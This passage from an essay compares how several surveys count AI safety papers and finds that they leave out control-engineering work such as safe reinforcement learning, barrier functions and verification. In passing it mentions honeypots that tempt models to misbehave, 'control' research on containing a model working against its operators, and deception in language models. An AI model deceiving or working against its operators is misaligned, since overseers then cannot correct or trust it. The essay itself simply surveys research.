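Safe reinforcement learning is prominent among these papers. It is one of four clusters in a map of the terms that occur together in titles and abstracts. The others cover supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and the human and social aims of safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight types of risk, of which unsafe exploration was the fifth most common. The least common, "undesirable behavior", contains the papers that discuss existential risk directly. They left out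 alignment forums, which partly explains this order.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) enlarged the collection to 1,780 papers. Most of the additions came from a list of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Jaime Fisac's Safe Robotics Lab at Princeton. Unsafe exploration is still a category of risk. Among the remedies, risk-averse reinforcement learning shares a category with scalable oversight, and formal verification shares one with honeypots, which are monitored traps that tempt a model to misbehave. This classification treats engineering and alignment methods as parts of one field.

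Both reviews exclude papers tied to a single application, unless they offer wider lessons. The newer review gives safe AI for electrical grids as an example of what it excludes. The rule makes sense for a survey of general methods, but it affects engineers most, because their safety cases and proofs usually concern particular systems. A proof that a neural network keeps a particular grid stable is AI safety work in the engineering sense, but the rule would probably exclude the paper because it concerns a single application.

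### Counts in which it is hard to find

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, starts from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller narrowed these to 11,831 with a keyword search, then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of those, 2,874 matched only safety keywords.

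The 114 safety keywords include "formal verification", "fail-safe" and "safety filters". They do not include safe reinforcement learning, constrained MDPs, safe exploration or shielding, although Roytburg and Miller mention safe exploration in their history of the field. "Safety filters" appears next to "guardrails" and "input/output filtering", so they probably had chatbots in mind rather than aircraft. A paper on constrained reinforcement learning could match only if it also used a listed keyword, such as "AI safety" or "autonomous systems".

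Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on a set of known safety papers, and the keywords matched about 91 per cent of them. But they had drawn those papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so the test could not detect subjects missing from the surveys.

The choice of conferences also affects the count. The twelve cover machine learning, language processing, ethics and security, and none specialises in control, robotics or verification. Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex at the Computer Aided Verification conference, which is not among the twelve. The count would exclude a similar paper presented there today, whatever words it used.

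Adding the right search term does not always help. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched for "safe exploration" and defined robustness research much as an engineer might, as ensuring that AI systems "stay within safe limits, regardless of the conditions encountered". But they were looking for groups of papers that cite one another, not individual papers. They kept a group only if at least 5 per cent of its papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI, then checked the remaining groups by hand.

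Three groups on robustness remained, with 6,154 papers in total. The largest, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. The smallest, with 781, was mainly about testing and verification. Safe exploration had no group of its own.

A subject can be missed in this way even if it has many papers. If 4 per cent of a group of 5,000 papers on reinforcement learning used the keywords, the group would fail the test and those 200 papers would not be counted. A group of 500 with 30 such papers, or 6 per cent, would pass. Toner and Acharya acknowledge that some work on learning rewards may be in general reinforcement-learning groups, which they did not count as safety research. The same probably happened to work on safe exploration.

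A 2026 count of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, uses a narrower definition of safety, centred on frontier models and misalignment. A language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety and assigned each to one of 17 subdomains. Interpretability is the largest, and there is no subdomain for safe reinforcement learning or formal verification. One subdomain, with nine papers, is called "control", but given the other subdomains, the word almost certainly refers to containing a model that may be working against its operators. A paper on constrained reinforcement learning would most naturally go under reliability or general capabilities, neither of which counts as safety in this scheme.

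Citation requirements can also exclude this work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that grew from about 350 papers to nearly 4,000. New papers were considered only if they cited at least three of the original ones. A paper on barrier functions that cites only other control engineering papers could not meet that condition. The database's creator acknowledges that it is biased towards its starting papers.

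### The broadest definition

The estimate of 45,000 papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Georgetown University research centre where Toner and Acharya did their study. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, these papers make up about 2 per cent of all AI research.

ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition covers alignment with human values, bias, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and their testing and verification in the settings where people use them. It doesn't mention safe reinforcement learning by name, but safety filters and much of the work on verifying neural networks clearly fit, and one of ETO's own examples is a driverless car, where a failure can kill someone.

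ETO excludes research that uses AI to solve an existing safety problem in another field, such as crime prevention. That rule would include a proof that an AI controller cannot cause a blackout but exclude a program that predicts blackouts. It seems better than the rule about applications because it depends on whether the AI is the source of the danger, not on how many industries could use the result.

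Some safe reinforcement learning may still fall outside ETO's definition, which concerns systems in use, whereas safe exploration is about harm during training. ETO also says that papers that rely on benchmark gains to show their value are less likely to qualify, and many papers that test algorithms in Safety Gym and its successors do this. In practice, ETO selects papers with a trained classifier, which it warns sometimes includes papers it should not.

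ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 are weak evidence that engineers are well represented. The Technical University of Munich has 340 papers, slightly more than Microsoft with 326. Bosch, the German car-parts maker, has 93, ahead of Nvidia with 83. But the figures do not show what the papers are about, and a Bosch paper could as easily be about image classifiers as brakes.

The effect of all these rules is easiest to see with three imaginary papers:

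| Paper | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Roytburg and Miller | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, at a machine-learning conference | Counts | Counts only if it also uses a listed keyword | Probably counts, unless it mainly reports benchmark gains |
| A barrier-function filter for a drone with no learned parts, at a control conference | Does not appear unless it mentions AI or learning | Does not appear | Counts only if ETO's data class it as AI |
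| A proof that a neural network keeps one electrical grid safe, in an engineering journal | Appears in the search but is too specific to keep | Does not appear | Probably counts |

The barrier-function paper is the hardest for everyone to classify. Its mathematics could protect a drone from unsafe commands equally well whether they came from a neural network or a human pilot, but nothing in the paper would show a connection to AI.

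### What the counts leave unmeasured

These counts show which papers match a given definition of AI safety, not whether researchers who study accidents or catastrophe regard the engineering work as part of their field. An alignment researcher might admire work on shields but never use the term, and an engineer might write "AI safety" in an abstract without having read anything about alignment.

A direct test would be to take 500 papers on constrained reinforcement learning, barrier functions, shields and network verification, and count how many use the term "AI safety" for their work, how many cite work on alignment, and how many alignment papers cite them. Someone could then survey researchers in each group about which of the 500 they consider part of their field.

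Roytburg and Miller carried out part of such a test for a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. They looked at who writes papers with whom and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Their method would also work for engineering and alignment, but their data would not, because most of the engineers publish outside the twelve conferences it covers.

### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

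Some engineers use the term "AI safety" in the name of their institution. An early brochure from the Stanford Center for AI Safety lists four professors. Clark Barrett and David Dill worked on formal verification, Mykel Kochenderfer on making decisions under uncertainty, and Dorsa Sadigh on autonomous systems that interact safely with people. Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer had helped develop Reluplex, and Kochenderfer had worked on ACAS X before that.

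The centre's mission was to develop "rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems" and to establish confidence in their behaviour and robustness, so that society could adopt them successfully. This is very close to the engineering usage, which covers both methods and evidence. The brochure divides the work into formal techniques, learning and control (which includes safe exploration), and transparency. Transparency includes fairness and explanation, so the centre's idea of safety was already wider than keeping machines out of harmful states. The brochure does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

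Stanford's centre is separate from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, a nonprofit that published a well-known statement on AI risk in 2023. The 35 laboratories in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's newer count include a "Center for AI Safety", presumably the one in San Francisco, but not Stanford's. Papers by Stanford's researchers could still have entered the count by other routes. Still, it is odd that a list meant to represent AI safety research omits a university centre with that name, and the omission suggests that the surveys behind the list focused mostly on alignment.

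A later Stanford Center for AI Safety brochure repeats the mission word for word but lists 15 professors. The newcomers include Emma Brunskill, who works on safe reinforcement learning, and Steve Luby, an epidemiologist interested in existential risks.

By February 2026 the Stanford Center for AI Safety had changed its mission. Its *Executive Overview* (2026) gives the mission as leading "research, education, and policy" to make AI safe, trustworthy and beneficial for humanity. A separate vision statement mentions robust safety guarantees, but also alignment with human values and the aim of shaping how the world governs AI. The mission no longer mentions rigorous techniques or confidence in a system's behaviour, although the centre still uses the phrase "rigorous techniques" at the top of its website.

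The research seems to have changed less than the mission. Two of the five areas in the overview are autonomous and safety-critical systems, and verification, validation and assurance. The other three are foundation models, human oversight, and governance. Somil Bansal, an affiliated professor, works on reachability, safety filters and barrier functions. The paragraph on the centre's philosophy is unchanged from the early brochure and still gives the use of AI in safety-critical systems as the reason the centre is needed. The centre has added alignment and governance to its engineering work without replacing it. The overview is also a prospectus for companies that might pay to join, so some of the new wording may reflect what sponsors want to read.

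The Stanford Center for AI Safety's annual meeting is better evidence of contact between the groups. The programme for the *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*, on 5 October, opened with Kochenderfer on how anyone can know that a system is safe. Later speakers included the head of safeguards at Anthropic and the head of safety at Cohere, another language model developer. Robert Moss, who helped validate ACAS X, and Sydney Katz were due to speak about monitoring safety continuously. Their company, Valgo, builds risk models for insuring autonomous machines.

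In one student talk on the programme, Houjun Liu was to present adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues had used to look for mid-air collisions, as a way to make language models safer and less deceptive. An aeronautics group is using its own tools to work on deception, a typical worry of alignment researchers. Sharing a programme does not show that the speakers think of themselves as one field.

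### York and the workshop on safety engineering

Safety engineers at the University of York do similar work under a different name. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy opened in 2024 with support from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, and continues a programme that began in 2018. Its researchers are known for AMLAS, a step-by-step guide to building a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. Both centres work on AI safety in the engineering sense, but a search for organisations with "AI safety" in their names would find only Stanford's.

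The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) has met since 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a long-running European conference on the safety of computer systems. The workshop's organisers evidently consider AI safety part of safety engineering. Because they chose this venue, Roytburg and Miller's count cannot include the workshop's papers, even those that use the right terms.

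### Why people leave the work out

The best-documented explanation is that the groups publish in different places. Roytburg and Miller's list of conferences shows how this leaves engineering papers out of a count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, and that the latest work often appears first in preprints and blog posts. A control engineer who reads journals and an alignment researcher who reads LessWrong could easily miss each other's results. This is an inference, because the counts cover where people publish, not what they read.

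Vocabulary also has a documented effect on searches. Roytburg and Miller list "AI control" under loss of control and describe it as constraining harmful behaviour, whereas an engineer uses "control" for steering any machine. "Robustness" also varies in meaning. In the groups that Toner and Acharya found, it mostly meant resistance to inputs designed to fool a network, but a control engineer would think of gusts of wind or worn brakes. These differences may also mislead people, but nobody has tested this.

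Industrial funding is a weaker explanation. The Stanford Center for AI Safety charges its members between $50,000 and $300,000 a year, and its sponsors include Ford, Siemens, IBM and Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks. Alignment researchers could conclude that companies will pay for this work anyway, which is part of the reason Critch gives robustness a low score. But the centre also lists as sponsors Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, two important funders of research on catastrophic risk, which evidently thought at least some of its work was worth funding. It is a guess that industrial sponsorship influences how other researchers classify the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding helps to divide AI safety from AI ethics, but they did not study this.

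Another explanation is that engineers take the specification as given. Roytburg and Miller say that AI safety researchers often trace failures to a badly specified objective. Someone who holds that view could accept every theorem about safety filters and still think the hard part comes earlier, when people decide what the filter should prevent. This explanation is an inference from published arguments, since researchers were not asked for their reasons in any of the counts. It is still the most convincing explanation in the case of alignment researchers who know the engineering work well, because the others mostly assume that researchers have overlooked that work.

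Research on AI accidents also covers systems whose objective is right. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 agenda, includes safe exploration, which is a problem even in that case. Engineers sometimes work on the specification itself rather than taking it as given. The first topic in Stanford's early brochure is how to write formal specifications for systems with AI components.

The idea that engineers have played little part in public advocacy has the least support. Alignment researchers have been visible through open letters and the San Francisco centre's statement, and journalists may have learned from them what "AI safety" means. But no count compares how often engineers and alignment researchers speak in public, and the idea has clear exceptions. Stanford's centre now includes policy in its mission, and John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, is credited on the International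 AI Safety Report of January 2025.

### Authors who work on both sides

Some researchers treat engineering and alignment as related subjects, so their careers are harder to divide between the two than search results are. Clark Barrett co-directs Stanford's centre and also signed the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. Dario Amodei, who worked on Safety Gym, now leads Anthropic. Fisac studies the safety of both robots and chatbots.

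A few such names are weak evidence about other researchers. In Roytburg and Miller's network of safety and ethics authors, the best-connected 1 per cent, about 46 people, lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. They take this as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general. Two fields can therefore share several prominent authors while most of their members never work together, and nobody has yet done the same analysis for engineering and alignment.
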